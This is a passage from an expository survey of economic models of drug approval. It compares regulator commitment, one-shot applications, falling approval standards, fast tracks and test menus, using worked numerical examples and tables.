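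The best promise also depends on the starting belief. Lowering the standard does the regulator more harm when a product is likely to reach the standard anyway, and it adds little testing, because the applicant rarely comes near giving up on such a product. The promised standard therefore rises with the starting belief, from the break-even belief (0.6 in the example) for the weakest products that anyone would test to the no-commitment standard (0.944) for the strongest. The regulator immediately approves products with a starting belief above 0.944. Products with a starting belief between 0.059, the lower limit for testing at this discount rate, and 0.148 are tested only if the regulator promises a standard. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, showed that a regulator could do better still by promising a standard that falls as bad results come in.

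### Why the regulator would break its promise

Suppose the regulator has promised to approve the product once the belief reaches 0.886, and test results have raised it to that level. Approving now gives the regulator an expected payoff of 0.715. If it breaks its promise and the game continues as if it had made none, the applicant will keep testing until the belief reaches 0.944 or falls to 0.148, and the regulator's expected payoff is 0.747. The applicant's expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.79, but dropping the product would be far worse, so the applicant pays for the extra tests.

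The regulator promises a more lenient standard to keep the applicant testing through bad results. Once the belief reaches 0.886, those tests are done and the leniency no longer benefits the regulator, so Henry and Ottaviani describe the commitment outcome as dynamically inconsistent. A regulator that could revise its promise after every favourable result would keep raising the standard until it reached the no-commitment standard. An applicant that foresees this will ignore the promise and give up at a belief of 0.148 rather than 0.118, which leaves both sides worse off than if the regulator could not revise its promise.

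Drug regulators deal with the same companies for decades, which may be enough to make the regulators keep their promises. In the example, breaking the promise gains the regulator 0.032 on one product. If later applicants stop believing it, the regulator falls back to the no-commitment outcome and loses 0.011 on every application that follows. Over three applications the losses total 0.033, which exceeds the gain, and a large agency handles many more than three. But this calculation assumes that later applicants can recognise a breach. A regulator that asks for another trial can usually cite a concern about the specific drug, and outsiders may be unable to tell a legitimate concern from a broken promise.

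Written rules make a breach easier to recognise. Nobody can check whether a regulator's belief has reached 0.93, so a workable promise has to refer to trial results. Henry and Ottaviani give the example of a regulator that defines the permitted margin of error before research starts, and they liken the commitment game to the drug approval rules that followed the US legislation of 1962. A regulator could announce that one successful pivotal trial will suffice. With the error rates assumed earlier, such a trial raises a belief from 0.3 to 0.93, which is very near the best promise without discounting. The regulator can still rewrite its guidance, and a company whose trials run for six or seven years has to take that into account.

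A statute is harder to change, and a company can ask a court to enforce it. But the regulator can then no longer fit the standard to the product. The best standard to promise is lower for a drug with a starting belief of 0.1 than for one that starts at 0.7, so a law that names a single level of evidence will be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second. A law also can't easily fix how much weight a trial deserves. As long as the regulator judges whether a trial was well designed and whether its patients resembled the people who will take the drug, it can raise the standard in practice without changing the law.

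## Which arrangement serves society best

Henry and Ottaviani compare the two arrangements by the total payoff of the regulator and the applicant. By that measure, one-shot applications serve society better than a promised standard whenever testing is expensive enough, though this result depends on what the total includes. The regulator itself does better with a promised standard, since it gains nothing on average from one-shot applications.

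### What a social planner would do

The benchmark is an imagined social planner who runs the tests, pays for them, decides on approval and adds up the gains and costs of both parties. She faces the same problem as Wald's statistician, but with different payoffs. In the running example, she gains 2 from approving a good product, 1 each for the applicant and the regulator. She loses 0.5 from approving a bad one, because the applicant's gain of 1 partly offsets the regulator's loss of 1.5. Her break-even belief is therefore 0.5/2.5 = 0.2, far below the regulator's 0.6.

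At the starting belief of 0.3 she would rather approve at once, for an expected payoff of 0.25, than reject. Testing is better still. Write $a = s/(1-s)$ and $b = S/(1-S)$ for the odds at her two standards. Without discounting, the conditions for Wald's problem reduce to

$$\ln\frac{b}{a} + b - a = 0.5\,\frac{m}{c}, \qquad \ln\frac{b}{a} + \frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{b} = 2\,\frac{m}{c}.$$

The social loss from a bad approval is 0.5 and the social gain from a good one is 2. With $c/m = 0.1$, the solution is $S \approx 0.628$ and $s \approx 0.055$. The planner's expected payoff is then 0.341, the highest that any arrangement between the applicant and the regulator can achieve.

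The table compares this optimum with the two regimes that work without discounting. A regulator that cannot commit would ask for near-certainty before approving if it did not discount. The figures for the running example, here and below, are original calculations, not taken from Henry and Ottaviani.

| | Social optimum | One-shot application | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval standard $S$ | 0.628 | 0.600 | 0.934 |
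| Rejection standard $s$ | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.118 |
| Good products lost | 10.5% | 10.1% | 31% |
| Bad products approved | 23% | 26% | 2% |
| Spending on tests | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.136 |
| Total payoff | 0.341 | 0.340 | 0.272 |

### Both errors, regime by regime

Henry and Ottaviani's fourth proposition compares the standards in each regime with the planner's. When tests cost anything, the applicant always gives up at a higher belief than the planner would. It gives up earliest when the regulator cannot commit, later when the regulator has promised a standard, and latest under one-shot application. The regulator benefits from a product that reaches a standard above 0.6, but the applicant ignores that benefit when deciding whether to pay for another test.

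The proposition ranks the beliefs at which testing ends. The share of good products lost usually follows the same order, but the order can differ when two regimes are close. In the example, the one-shot applicant gives up at a very slightly higher belief than the planner, yet loses slightly fewer good products because the belief doesn't have to rise as far to reach approval.

Whether a regime approves too many bad products or too few depends on the cost of testing. The one-shot standard stays at 0.6 whatever tests cost, while the planner's falls toward her break-even belief of 0.2 as tests become more expensive, because she pays for them. In the example, the two standards are equal at $c/m \approx 0.108$. Below that cost, a one-shot applicant gets too many bad products approved, and above it too few. A regulator that can promise a standard nearly always sets it higher than the planner would.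 The exceptions are products whose starting belief is just above 0.055, for which the regulator's best promise is close to 0.6.

Delay shifts the result in the same direction as cost. With $r/m = 0.1$, the planner approves at a belief of about 0.52, so even the one-shot standard is too strict. At that discount rate, the totals are 0.316 for the planner, 0.313 for one-shot application, 0.227 for commitment and 0.178 for a regulator that cannot commit.

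### Why a single application can beat a promise

According to the fifth proposition, both parties do better with commitment than without it, as the previous section's figures showed. More surprisingly, one-shot application produces a higher total payoff than commitment once the cost of testing passes a certain level.

1. The regulator never approves below its break-even belief. Of the three regimes, one-shot application has the lowest approval standard that is possible, and the others go higher.
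2. A higher approval standard makes the applicant give up sooner. One-shot application therefore also has the lowest rejection standard, and that standard is still no lower than the planner's.
3. The planner's approval standard falls as tests become more expensive, and eventually passes below the regulator's break-even belief, because she counts the applicant's gain and the regulator doesn't.
4. Beyond that cost, all the regimes are too strict on approval and too quick to give up. One-shot application is the least wrong on both.
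5. At exactly that cost, one-shot application reaches the social optimum, while commitment falls short of it. One-shot application must therefore still be ahead when tests are a little cheaper.

The fifth step holds because the regulator's expected payoff is zero under one-shot application, so the whole social gain goes to the applicant. By maximizing its own payoff, the applicant therefore also maximizes the social gain, given that approval comes at 0.6. It gives up when the planner would if she also had to approve at 0.6.

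The cost in the running example is just below that level, and one-shot application falls short of the optimum by less than 0.001. Out of a hundred products, it gets about six more good ones approved than commitment does, worth 12.4 to society, and about seventeen more bad ones, which do 8.3 of harm. Applicants also spend 2.7 less on tests, so the total is 34.0 under one-shot application and 27.2 under commitment.

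When tests are free and nobody discounts the future, the ranking reverses. The committed regulator gets full information, so it approves every good product and no bad ones, for a total of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. One-shot application yields the ideal persuader's total of 0.5. In the example, the two regimes give equal totals at about $c/m = 0.035$, roughly a third of the assumed cost.

Henry and Ottaviani argue that their result also holds against the more flexible promise McClellan studied, in which the approval standard falls after bad results. That standard never drops below the regulator's break-even belief. When testing is expensive enough that the planner's standard is below that belief, one-shot application is still closer to the optimum.

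### Three premises behind the result

The benchmark counts the applicant's profit as a social gain. If society cares only about the regulator's payoff, which stands for the welfare of patients, one-shot application is worth 0 and commitment 0.186. One-shot application is best in the example only if society gives the applicant's payoff at least 0.73 times the weight of the regulator's.

Profit may not count as a benefit to society, for instance if a new drug mostly takes sales from an equally good rival. If tests still count as using up real resources, society's payoff is the regulator's payoff minus the cost of tests. Commitment then gives 0.050, close to the best possible figure of 0.052, while one-shot application gives −0.109.

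| What society counts | One-shot application | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties' payoffs | 0.340 | 0.272 |
| The regulator's payoff only | 0 | 0.186 |
| The regulator's payoff minus the cost of tests | −0.109 | 0.050 |
| Both parties' payoffs, minus a loss of 1 to outsiders per bad approval | 0.161 | 0.257 |

The best argument for counting the applicant's profit as part of society's welfare is that some of the regulator's loss on a bad product may be money that patients pay to the applicant. Society as a whole does not lose that money, but it would appear to if the payment were counted and the profit were not. The argument works for an expensive drug that does little, but less well for one that injures people.

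Economists have also proposed benchmarks other than the sum of the two payoffs. The planner in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) wants to raise welfare, limit the worst-case harm from mistaken conclusions, and encourage research for its own sake. The paper justifies combining these objectives on the grounds that legislators give regulators such as the FDA several distinct objectives. In the running example, the two added objectives both favour commitment, because it leads to far fewer approvals of bad products and about a quarter more testing.

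The regulator ignores the applicant's profit. Suppose instead that it shares the planner's objective and can make a binding promise. It could promise a standard of 0.6 and get the one-shot outcome, so it can do at least that well, and its best promise, about 0.62, yields 0.341. If the same regulator had to answer one-shot applications, it would immediately approve a product with a starting belief of 0.3, yielding 0.25. Commitment therefore beats one-shot application when the regulator counts everything the benchmark counts. Henry and Ottaviani's result concerns a regulator that makes promises in the interest of patients alone.

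Finally, the model leaves out everyone except the two parties. In the example, commitment overtakes one-shot application if each bad approval also causes outsiders a loss of more than about 0.41, which is little more than a quarter of the loss the regulator already counts. If that loss is 1, commitment yields 0.257 and one-shot application yields 0.161.

Much of this gap arises because the regulator ignores outsiders' losses. If it adds their loss of 1 to its own 1.5, its break-even belief rises to 0.714, and the one-shot applicant has to meet that standard. The totals are then nearly equal, at about 0.23 for one-shot application and 0.24 for commitment. Benefits to outsiders, such as the protection a vaccine gives to unvaccinated people, favor one-shot application because it gets more good products approved.

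*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a firm that earns the same profit from a good product as from a bad one. A good product may also bring others a benefit that the firm cannot collect, while the harm from a bad product falls on others. If the authorities set the socially ideal standards for approval and later withdrawal, a firm that collects the whole benefit of a good product tests too much, because it counts the full gain and none of the harm. A firm that collects only a small part of the benefit tests too little. The authorities should therefore set tougher standards than the ideal ones in the first case, to discourage testing, and more lenient ones in the second. The paper places new COVID-19 vaccines in the second case.

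### Prices and subsidies

Drug companies earn their profit from sales, so Henry and Ottaviani add a price $P$ that goes from patients to the applicant. The running example is the case $P = 1$, with a good drug worth 2 to patients before they pay and a bad one worth −0.5. The price drops out of the total, but it changes what each party does. A higher price makes the applicant more persistent, and makes the regulator stricter because patients have to pay for drugs that fail them. The regulator's break-even belief is now

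$$\frac{0.5 + P}{2.5}.$$

Their sixth proposition is that one-shot application gives the higher total when the price is above some level, and commitment does below it. In the example, that level is about 0.41. At a price of 0.3, the regulator breaks even at a belief of only 0.32, so a one-shot applicant gets drugs approved on weak evidence. The total is then 0.267 for one-shot application and 0.291 for commitment. At a price of 0.5, the totals are 0.310 and 0.292. At 1.07, the regulator's break-even belief equals the planner's approval standard of 0.628, and one-shot application reaches the social optimum.

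The proposition assumes that the price is fixed before testing starts. Henry and Ottaviani justify this by noting that in the United States insurers negotiate most drug prices, while the FDA decides on approval. If the applicant could instead name its price when it applied, it would take the regulator's whole gain, so it would count every benefit of the drug as its own and test as the planner would in any regime. If the other side could name the price at that point, it would offer next to nothing for a drug whose tests were already paid for. The applicant would foresee this and run no tests.

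A government can also subsidize half the cost of every test, which makes the applicant as persistent as doubling its gain from approval would. At a standard of 0.9, the applicant again loses 12 percent of good products instead of 27 percent. Society pays for about 50 percent more testing, but the total still rises from 0.291 to 0.310.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies a subsidy that the regulator pays only if it approves the product. Before testing, the regulator announces what fraction of the total cost it will refund. The applicant then chooses the size of each trial in turn, or drops out. A larger refund that doesn't change the applicant's plan only costs the regulator more.

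In simulations with public data on antibiotics, this procedure raised social utility by more than 35 percent compared with ordinary trials without stages. The figure combines the effects of the subsidy and of testing in stages. Social utility here is a narrower measure than the planner's. It is the public benefit of approved products minus the refunds, and it leaves out the applicant's profit and remaining costs. It also includes no loss from bad approvals, which the regulator limits through the strictness of its test.

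### Leaving the decision to a stricter party

A planner who has to answer one-shot applications can harm society by approving every product that is worth approving when the application arrives. She would approve at any belief of 0.2 or more, and the applicant knows it. If a product's starting belief is 0.15, the applicant tests until the belief reaches 0.2 and then applies. Approval at that point is worth exactly zero to society, so society is left with a net loss equal to the cost of the tests, which averages 0.048. If she leaves the decision to the regulator that counts only patients, the applicant has to reach 0.6, and society's total becomes 0.085.

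Henry and Ottaviani's seventh proposition covers both this case and that of more promising products. At a starting belief of 0.3, the planner would approve without any tests, for a payoff of 0.25, but delegation gives her 0.340. For such products, delegation helps only within a range of prices, from 0.25 to about 1.97 in the example. Above that range, the stricter party demands so much testing that the planner should keep the decision and approve immediately. She should also keep it when the starting belief is above her own approval standard.

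Henry and Ottaviani see a parallel to delegation in the early twentieth century, when the American government had little power to ask for evidence and the American Medical Association judged new drugs on behalf of patients. The planner no longer gains from delegating once she can make binding promises, because she can then set a strict standard herself.

### Setting a standard to prevent testing

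A planner who can commit will sometimes choose a standard so high that the applicant runs no tests. A regulator that considers only patients' welfare would never do this, since it pays nothing for tests and may learn something from them.

Suppose the price is 1.5 and the starting belief is 0.05. The planner would not test this product, because it starts below her rejection standard of 0.055. But the applicant stands to gain a lot from approval. If it can win approval at 0.628, it will test until the belief either reaches that level or falls to 0.040, and society loses about 0.004 on average. If the planner promises approval only at 0.74 or above, the applicant drops the product at the start. The loss on one product is small, but a high price attracts many products of this kind.

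The eighth proposition describes the planner's best promise for a range of prices that are not too high. She prevents testing of products whose starting belief is below a threshold. For the other products, if the price is low, the applicant tests too little, so she promises a more lenient standard than she would insist on without a commitment. If the price is high, the applicant tests too much, so she promises a stricter one. In the example, the dividing price is 1.07, where the applicant's incentives need no correction. When the price is high, her promise also becomes more lenient as the starting belief rises, the reverse of what a regulator acting for patients would do.

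This reasoning matters most where tests use something scarcer than the applicant's money. Henry and Ottaviani mention cancer immunotherapy, which had about 1,000 trials under way in 2017, so many that researchers had difficulty finding patients. Each company compares its own costs with the profit from approval and ignores that its trial makes it harder for other companies to fill theirs. Henry and Ottaviani also interpret FDA's power to put a proposed trial on hold as a way to use the starting belief to decide which tests to prevent. The agency can impose a hold without announcing a standard, and can stop one weak product without becoming stricter towards the rest.

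## Standards that move as results arrive

The arrangements compared so far keep the same approval standard throughout testing. McClellan's falling standard is also a binding promise, and it does better for the regulator because the applicant can quit at any time.

Take the running example with mild discounting ($r/m = 0.1$). The regulator's best fixed promise is 0.886, and the applicant gives up at 0.118, which leaves the regulator with nothing. Suppose the regulator has promised that at this point, and not before, it will lower the standard to 0.75. The applicant now keeps testing until the belief falls to about 0.084. Roughly 5 percent of these nearly abandoned products climb to 0.75, and each approval there is worth 0.375 to the regulator. Nothing changes for products that reach 0.886 without first falling to 0.118. The regulator's expected payoff rises from 0.140 to 0.151, and the applicant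 gains as well. (The figures for the running example in this section are original calculations.)

Any fixed standard above the regulator's break-even belief can be improved in the same way. An applicant cannot get the concession early by threatening to leave, because the regulator has promised it only in response to results that both sides can see.

### The best rule

At 0.084 the applicant is again about to quit, and the same reasoning supports another concession by the regulator. McClellan proves that the best promise is the limit of this process, with many tiny concessions, each made as late as possible.

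1. The standard stays at its starting level until the belief falls to the point where the applicant would quit.
2. From then on, each new low in the belief lowers the standard by just enough to make the applicant willing to continue.
3. When results improve, the standard stays where it is. It never rises again.
4. If the belief falls to a fixed lower limit, the regulator makes no further concession and testing ends.

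To apply the rule, the regulator only needs to know the current belief and the lowest belief so far. The regulator sets the size of each concession using the applicant's best reply. An applicant facing a fixed standard of 0.89 would quit when the belief fell to 0.12, so the regulator sets the standard at 0.89 when the belief reaches a new low of 0.12.

In the example, the standard starts at 0.946 and begins to fall when the belief drops below 0.149. When the lowest belief reached is 0.059, the standard is 0.6, the regulator's break-even belief, and the regulator does not lower it further. The table follows one product under this rule.

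| What happens | Current belief | Lowest belief so far | Approval standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing starts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.946 |
| Early results are poor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.946 |
| Results improve | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.946 |
| A long run of bad results | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.890 |
| Results improve | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.890 |
| Results worsen, but without a new low | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.890 |
| More bad results | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.782 |
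| A long recovery | 0.782 | 0.09 | 0.782, so the regulator approves |

The first setback does not change the standard, because an applicant at 0.20 would continue anyway. During the second, the standard starts to fall once the belief drops below 0.149, and it reaches 0.890 when the belief is at its lowest. The recovery to 0.50 does not raise the standard. The later fall to 0.15 does not lower it either, since an applicant facing 0.890 quits only at 0.12. The regulator lowers the standard further only if the belief reaches a new low.

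The regulator could keep the applicant testing in other ways, such as lowering the standard sharply now and raising it later. McClellan shows that the regulator does best by keeping the standard constant for as long as it can. Lowering it early benefits every applicant, including the many that would have continued anyway, whereas lowering it when the evidence reaches a new low benefits only those about to quit.

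This is also why the falling standard starts out stricter than the best fixed one. A fixed standard has to be lenient to every applicant to keep the unlucky ones testing. Here are the two standards side by side.

| | Best fixed standard | Best falling standard |
|---|---|---|
| Approval standard | 0.886 | 0.946, falling to 0.6 |
| Belief at which testing ends | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| Chance of approval | 24% | 29% |
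| Good products lost | 30% | 14% |
| Bad products approved | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Average testing time (units of $1/m$) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Regulator's expected payoff | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Applicant's expected payoff | 0.087 | 0.048 |

The falling standard halves the loss of good products and lets through hardly any more bad ones, but it leaves the applicant worse off. Each concession only just makes further testing worthwhile, so the applicant's expected payoff is zero at every new low, and its payoff at the start is the same as if the standard were fixed at 0.946. The two parties' payoffs add up to 0.213, compared with 0.227 under the fixed promise, so the more flexible promise is slightly worse when both parties count equally.

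Unlike the best fixed standard, the best falling rule does not depend on the starting belief, so the regulator doesn't need a separate promise for each product. Applicants that start at 0.3 and 0.7 both face an initial standard of 0.946, and one that starts at 0.1 joins the same rule partway down, at 0.825.

### Holding the applicant to its decision

The standard has to move only because the applicant can leave partway through. McClellan also considers an applicant that can refuse to start but, once it starts, must continue until the regulator releases it. Fixed standards for approval and rejection are then best, because the regulator only has to make the whole program worth joining, and it can do so by setting the two levels at the start.

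In the example, the regulator would approve the product when the belief that it is good reached about 0.92, and would let the applicant stop testing only when that belief fell to about 0.02. Only 5 percent of good products would go unapproved. The regulator's expected payoff would be 0.188 and the applicant's would be zero, but regulators rarely have the power to keep an applicant testing in this way.

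Once the applicant can leave, the regulator is again tempted to break its promise. If the belief falls to 0.12 and then recovers to 0.890, the regulator would like to return to the standard of 0.946 instead of approving. McClellan shows that, when the applicant has no private information, an equilibrium without commitment can produce the same outcome as the best promise the regulator could commit to. Henry and Ottaviani's no-commitment game has no such equilibrium because the parties' behaviour there depends only on the current belief. If behaviour can depend on the past, the applicant can respond to a broken promise by quitting, which gives the regulator a reason to keep its promise.

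Regulators could apply the rule through repeated trials. Suppose a trial succeeds if it raises the log odds by 3.71, which takes a belief from 0.3 to 0.946. The first trial fails when the belief has dropped to 0.149. If the regulator allows a second trial with the same criterion, a success raises the belief from 0.149 to only 0.877, so the regulator approves on weaker total evidence than the first trial required. McClellan suggests this as a reason why regulators accept new trials after a failed one, when a single decision maker with a fixed standard would not.

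McClellan also cites the FDA's treatment of Alzheimer's drugs. After many failed trials discouraged investment, the agency proposed in 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial. The parallel is loose because the failures involved many drugs and the model concerns only one. It holds if failures of similar drugs make a company pessimistic about its own, a case he analysed in an earlier version of the paper.

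### Longer testing and more mistaken approvals

With a fixed standard of 0.886, 11 percent of approved products are bad, however long the tests took. With a falling standard, the share depends on how low the belief fell during testing. About 5 percent of products approved at the initial standard of 0.946 are bad. The share is 11 percent if the belief fell to 0.12, 22 percent if it fell to 0.09, and close to 40 percent if it came near the lower limit. Products whose belief fell that far and recovered usually took longer to test, so McClellan predicts more mistakes among approvals that followed long testing.

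Each of these late approvals was worth making, though a regulator that looked only at them might conclude that it had become careless. The standard never falls below the break-even belief, and without the concessions the applicant would have abandoned the good products approved late. In the example, 10 percent of approved products over the whole range are bad, slightly fewer than under the fixed promise.

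The prediction that slow approvals go wrong more often is hard to use as a test of the theory. McClellan notes that a single decision maker would show the same pattern if quality could take many values instead of two. A product of middling quality produces ambiguous results for a long time, and the decision maker is more likely to misjudge it. Data showing this pattern would therefore fit a regulator whether or not it makes concessions.

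### A fast track for optimistic applicants

So far the applicant and the regulator have started from the same belief. A drug company usually knows more, for instance from laboratory work and animal studies that the regulator did not see. McClellan lets the applicant be one of two types, an optimist with a high starting belief or a pessimist with a low one. The regulator doesn't know which type it faces, but it can offer two approval rules and let the applicant choose between them by stating its type.

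The optimist needs less evidence to reach any given belief. If the regulator takes applicants at their word, the pessimist will also claim to be an optimist. Payments such as a deposit that the applicant forfeits if the product fails could solve this problem, but in the model the regulator cannot charge or pay the applicant.

The best rule for the optimist can be a fast track that starts with a low approval standard. If early results push the belief down to a set level, the regulator removes the applicant from the fast track and abruptly raises the standard. The applicant may continue testing, and the standard then declines gradually as the belief reaches new lows. The standard eventually levels off, and from there it works like the falling standard above. The pessimist gets an ordinary falling standard from the start.

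An example shows why the jump deters a false claim. Suppose optimists start with a belief of 0.5 and pessimists with 0.2, and the regulator believes whatever the applicant says. The fast track ends in approval when the regulator's belief reaches 0.8 and in removal when it falls to 0.2. An honest optimist has an even chance of approval. A pessimist who claims to be an optimist needs the same results but expects worse ones. Results that raise the regulator's belief from 0.5 to 0.8 raise the pessimist's own belief from 0.2 to 0.5, and results that lower the regulator's belief to 0.2 lower the pessimist's to 0.059. The pessimist therefore has a 32 percent chance of approval on the fast track and a 68 percent chance of removal.

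The penalty after removal is also heavier for the pessimist. Suppose the regulator raises the standard to 0.873, with the costs of the running example and no discounting. A pessimist with a belief of 0.059 quits immediately, because its own belief would have to reach about 0.63 for approval. An honest optimist at 0.2 keeps testing and would give up only if its belief fell to about 0.1. Rejecting the product outright would punish the pessimist just as much, but the regulator would then lose the honest optimist too.

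McClellan describes this as postponing the penalty until the results have separated the two types. Both the penalty and the removal do some harm to honest optimists and to the regulator, so the regulator wants them to fall after results that a pessimist thinks likely and an optimist thinks unlikely. A high standard from the first day would hurt both types before any results could tell them apart. (The levels in the example show how the penalty works. Whether they suffice to stop false claims depends on how much a pessimist can expect on its own track.)

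After another run of bad results, the pessimist would strictly prefer to quit, so the regulator can lower the standard from its higher level until the pessimist is again just indifferent between quitting and continuing. This helps the honest optimist without making a false claim more valuable. FDA's fast-track programmes are similar in that a drug can be removed from the programme after disappointing trials.

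A fast track is not always best. McClellan derives the form of the rules for optimists who are confident enough, and for some parameters the optimist's standard is higher than the pessimist's throughout. This can happen because the regulator may need to be very lenient with pessimists to get them to test. He shows that the optimist's initial standard is no higher than the pessimist's if even the pessimist's initial belief is above the regulator's break-even belief.

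The regulator's ability to commit matters more when the applicant has private information. To get a pessimistic applicant to be honest, the regulator may have to promise approval at a belief below its own break-even level. Once the belief reaches that level, the regulator would rather reject, so it needs to be able to bind itself in advance.

Private information also changes who should pay for tests. When the applicant and the regulator have the same information, a higher testing cost always hurts the regulator, because the applicant quits sooner. When the applicant knows more, a higher cost can help, because pessimistic applicants are the first to find it too expensive to make a false claim. McClellan offers this as an argument for leaving drug companies, rather than the government, to pay for their trials.

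The regulator does better when the applicant knows for certain whether its product is good. Suppose the regulator in the running example keeps the falling rule that begins at 0.946. An applicant that knows its product is bad would have to raise the log odds by 3.7 through luck alone, but testing is worthwhile for it only if the gap is within about 2.6, so it never starts testing. Every product tested is therefore good, and the regulator's payoff rises from 0.165 to about 0.20.

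### Sorting applicants with weaker promises

In McClellan's model, the regulator can commit to an approval rule that covers every possible sequence of results. In other models, the regulator has less power, and different mechanisms make applicants reveal what they know.

In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo 2016), a supervisor is in the regulator's position. It too can commit fully to a rule and cannot use money, but it can only limit the amount of experimentation. The conflict is the reverse of the one in drug approval. A project produces successes at random moments, at either a high or a low rate, and the experimenter wants to continue for too long because it values successes more than the supervisor does. The experimenter also has private information about the rate. Under the best rule, it may continue until the belief that the rate is high falls to a cutoff. Pessimistic experimenters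 stop before they reach the limit, though still later than the supervisor would like. The limit binds for optimistic ones and makes the most optimistic stop too early.

Guo shows that a sliding deadline can implement the cutoff, with each success postponing the deadline. The supervisor never wants to change the rule later, so it has no reason to break its promise. In drug regulation, this model fits cases in which a company wants to keep testing a weak product and uses up scarce patients. It is less useful for cases in which a company is about to give up, because Guo's supervisor controls how long experiments last, while McClellan's applicant can quit.

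A regulator may be able to promise only a date. *Dynamic Screening with Stochastic Evidence* (Honryo, 2026) models an applicant that either knows its product is bad or is nearly sure it is good. Only a good product can produce a favourable result, which arrives at a random time. Each period of review lowers both sides' payoffs. The regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so it breaks even on approval when it believes the product has a one-half probability of being good.

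If the regulator makes no promise, some applicants with bad products drop out immediately and the others leave gradually. Those who stay hope for approval without a favourable result, which the regulator grants just often enough to cover their costs. Dropouts raise the regulator's belief that the remaining products are good, but the lack of a favourable result lowers it by more. The belief therefore falls steadily to one half, and the regulator then rejects.

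A deadline alone makes things worse for the regulator. If everyone knows that the review will end early, fewer bad applicants drop out at the start, and the review ends before others would have dropped out. But if the regulator also makes a binding promise to reject any product without a favourable result by the deadline, an applicant that knows its product is bad has no hope of approval and never applies.

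The formulas in Honryo's paper allow a comparison of the three cases. Suppose a good product produces a favourable result at an average rate of one per year, 30 percent of products are good, and the nearly sure applicant is wrong 5 percent of the time. Each year of review lowers that applicant's payoff by 0.2 and the regulator's by 0.1. Without a promise, the process ends after at most 2.9 years and the regulator's payoff is 0.248. If the regulator imposes a one-year deadline without promising anything more, its payoff falls to 0.158. If it promises to reject, the best deadline is 4.3 years, the longest the applicant will tolerate, and its payoff is 0.260.

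The promise loses its advantage when favourable results arrive slowly relative to the applicant's cost. A good applicant may then decide not to apply if it can win approval only through a favourable result. Without the promise, it stays in the process because it might be approved without such a result. Honryo shows that the promise is always better if waiting costs the regulator at least as much as it costs the good applicant. Otherwise, the promise is better if the arrival rate is more than twice the good applicant's cost per period. A random approval rule combined with a deadline would do better still, but Honryo regards it as impractical because outsiders could not verify that the regulator had followed it.

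Some regulators cannot promise anything about approval but can still decide which tests they will accept, as FDA does when it issues guidance on trials. In *Delegating Experiments* (Wittbrodt and Yoder 2025), the regulator publishes a menu of permitted tests, the applicant picks one and pays for it, and the regulator then approves if its belief is above the break-even level.

The applicant's choice from the menu can reveal how likely it thinks its product is to be good. Suppose a good product passes the demanding test 95 percent of the time and a bad one 5 percent of the time, while the rates for an easier test are 60 and 10 percent. An applicant who thinks its product has a 0.5 chance of being good expects to pass the demanding test 50 percent of the time and the easier one 35 percent of the time. For an applicant with a belief of 0.2, the chances are 23 and 20 percent. If approval is worth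 1 and the demanding test costs 0.1 more, the first applicant chooses the demanding test and the second chooses the easier one. They choose differently because the tests differ in what medical researchers call Youden's index, the difference between a test's pass rates for good and bad products. More optimistic applicants value a high index more, so a workable menu must give them tests with a higher index.

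Sorting makes it harder for an applicant to win approval if it reveals pessimism about its product. Wittbrodt and Yoder give an example with a break-even belief of 2/3 and a test that a good product passes 90 percent of the time and a bad one 10 percent. If all applicants take this test and their average belief is 1/3, a pass raises the regulator's belief to 9/11, and the regulator approves. If the regulator knows that the applicant's belief is only 1/8, a pass raises the regulator's belief to only 9/16, and the regulator rejects. A pessimistic applicant would therefore rather take the same test as everyone else.

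Even so, Wittbrodt and Yoder prove that the regulator never does better with a menu on which different types choose the same test. If knowing an applicant's type would lead the regulator to reject it despite a pass, approving that type was bad for the regulator. The regulator can instead move that type to a test meant for a more pessimistic applicant, or to no test, and adjust the other choices so that no applicant wants to lie.

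The drawback is that, for all participating applicants except the most optimistic and perhaps the least optimistic, the test rejects more good products than any test that would make both sides better off. The regulator may also leave the most pessimistic applicants with no useful test. McClellan's regulator can lower the approval standard to keep a discouraged applicant testing, but a regulator that controls only the menu of tests cannot, because it will always reject a product when its belief that the product is good is below its break-even level.

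### When only the timing of the application reveals anything

*Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) models a regulator that cannot make commitments and can only accept or reject what a company submits. The company knows more about the product's quality than the regulator does. It can run up to two tests with public results, and at each stage it decides whether to submit, test again or withdraw. Tests and submissions both cost money.

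The regulator can then learn from when a company submits. Companies with the most favorable private information and good first results submit early, while those with weaker prospects withdraw or run more tests. The strongest companies often spend the least because they need less evidence, whereas in many models in which people reveal their quality by spending money, the best types spend the most. The regulator can discourage the worst products but cannot separate those just below its standard from those just above, so approving a product is often worth no more to it than rejecting it.

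The effect of company size on the regulator's mistakes depends on how long testing lasted. Carpenter and Ting assume that large companies can test more cheaply. If a large company submits after little testing, the regulator gives it some credit for not having needed more. It is warier of a small company, which may have skipped expensive tests to hide a poor product. The regulator therefore accepts more early submissions from large companies, and approves more of their bad products. After long testing, the pattern reverses. The regulator trusts a small company more because one that has paid for several expensive tests probably believes in its product. It is suspicious of a large company that could test cheaply and still did not submit earlier. The regulator also rejects more good products from small companies after little testing, and more from large companies after long testing.

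Carpenter and Ting tested the model's predictions about false positives on 25 years of FDA new drug approvals, using two measures of mistaken approval. They narrowed the sample step by step to match the model's conditions more closely. Under particular conditions, they found that mistaken approvals became less common as company size increased, which would be surprising if regulators simply gave in to powerful companies. The result supports the model but doesn't rule out other explanations, because the data are observational and large companies differ from small ones in more than the cost of tests, for instance in how well they run trials.

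## Statistical thresholds and who chooses to be tested

A company that pays for a trial shows some faith in its drug, since it would otherwise keep the money. Most researchers who study this signal model approval as a threshold on the p-value, which is the rule regulators announce in practice, rather than a threshold on the regulator's belief that the drug works.

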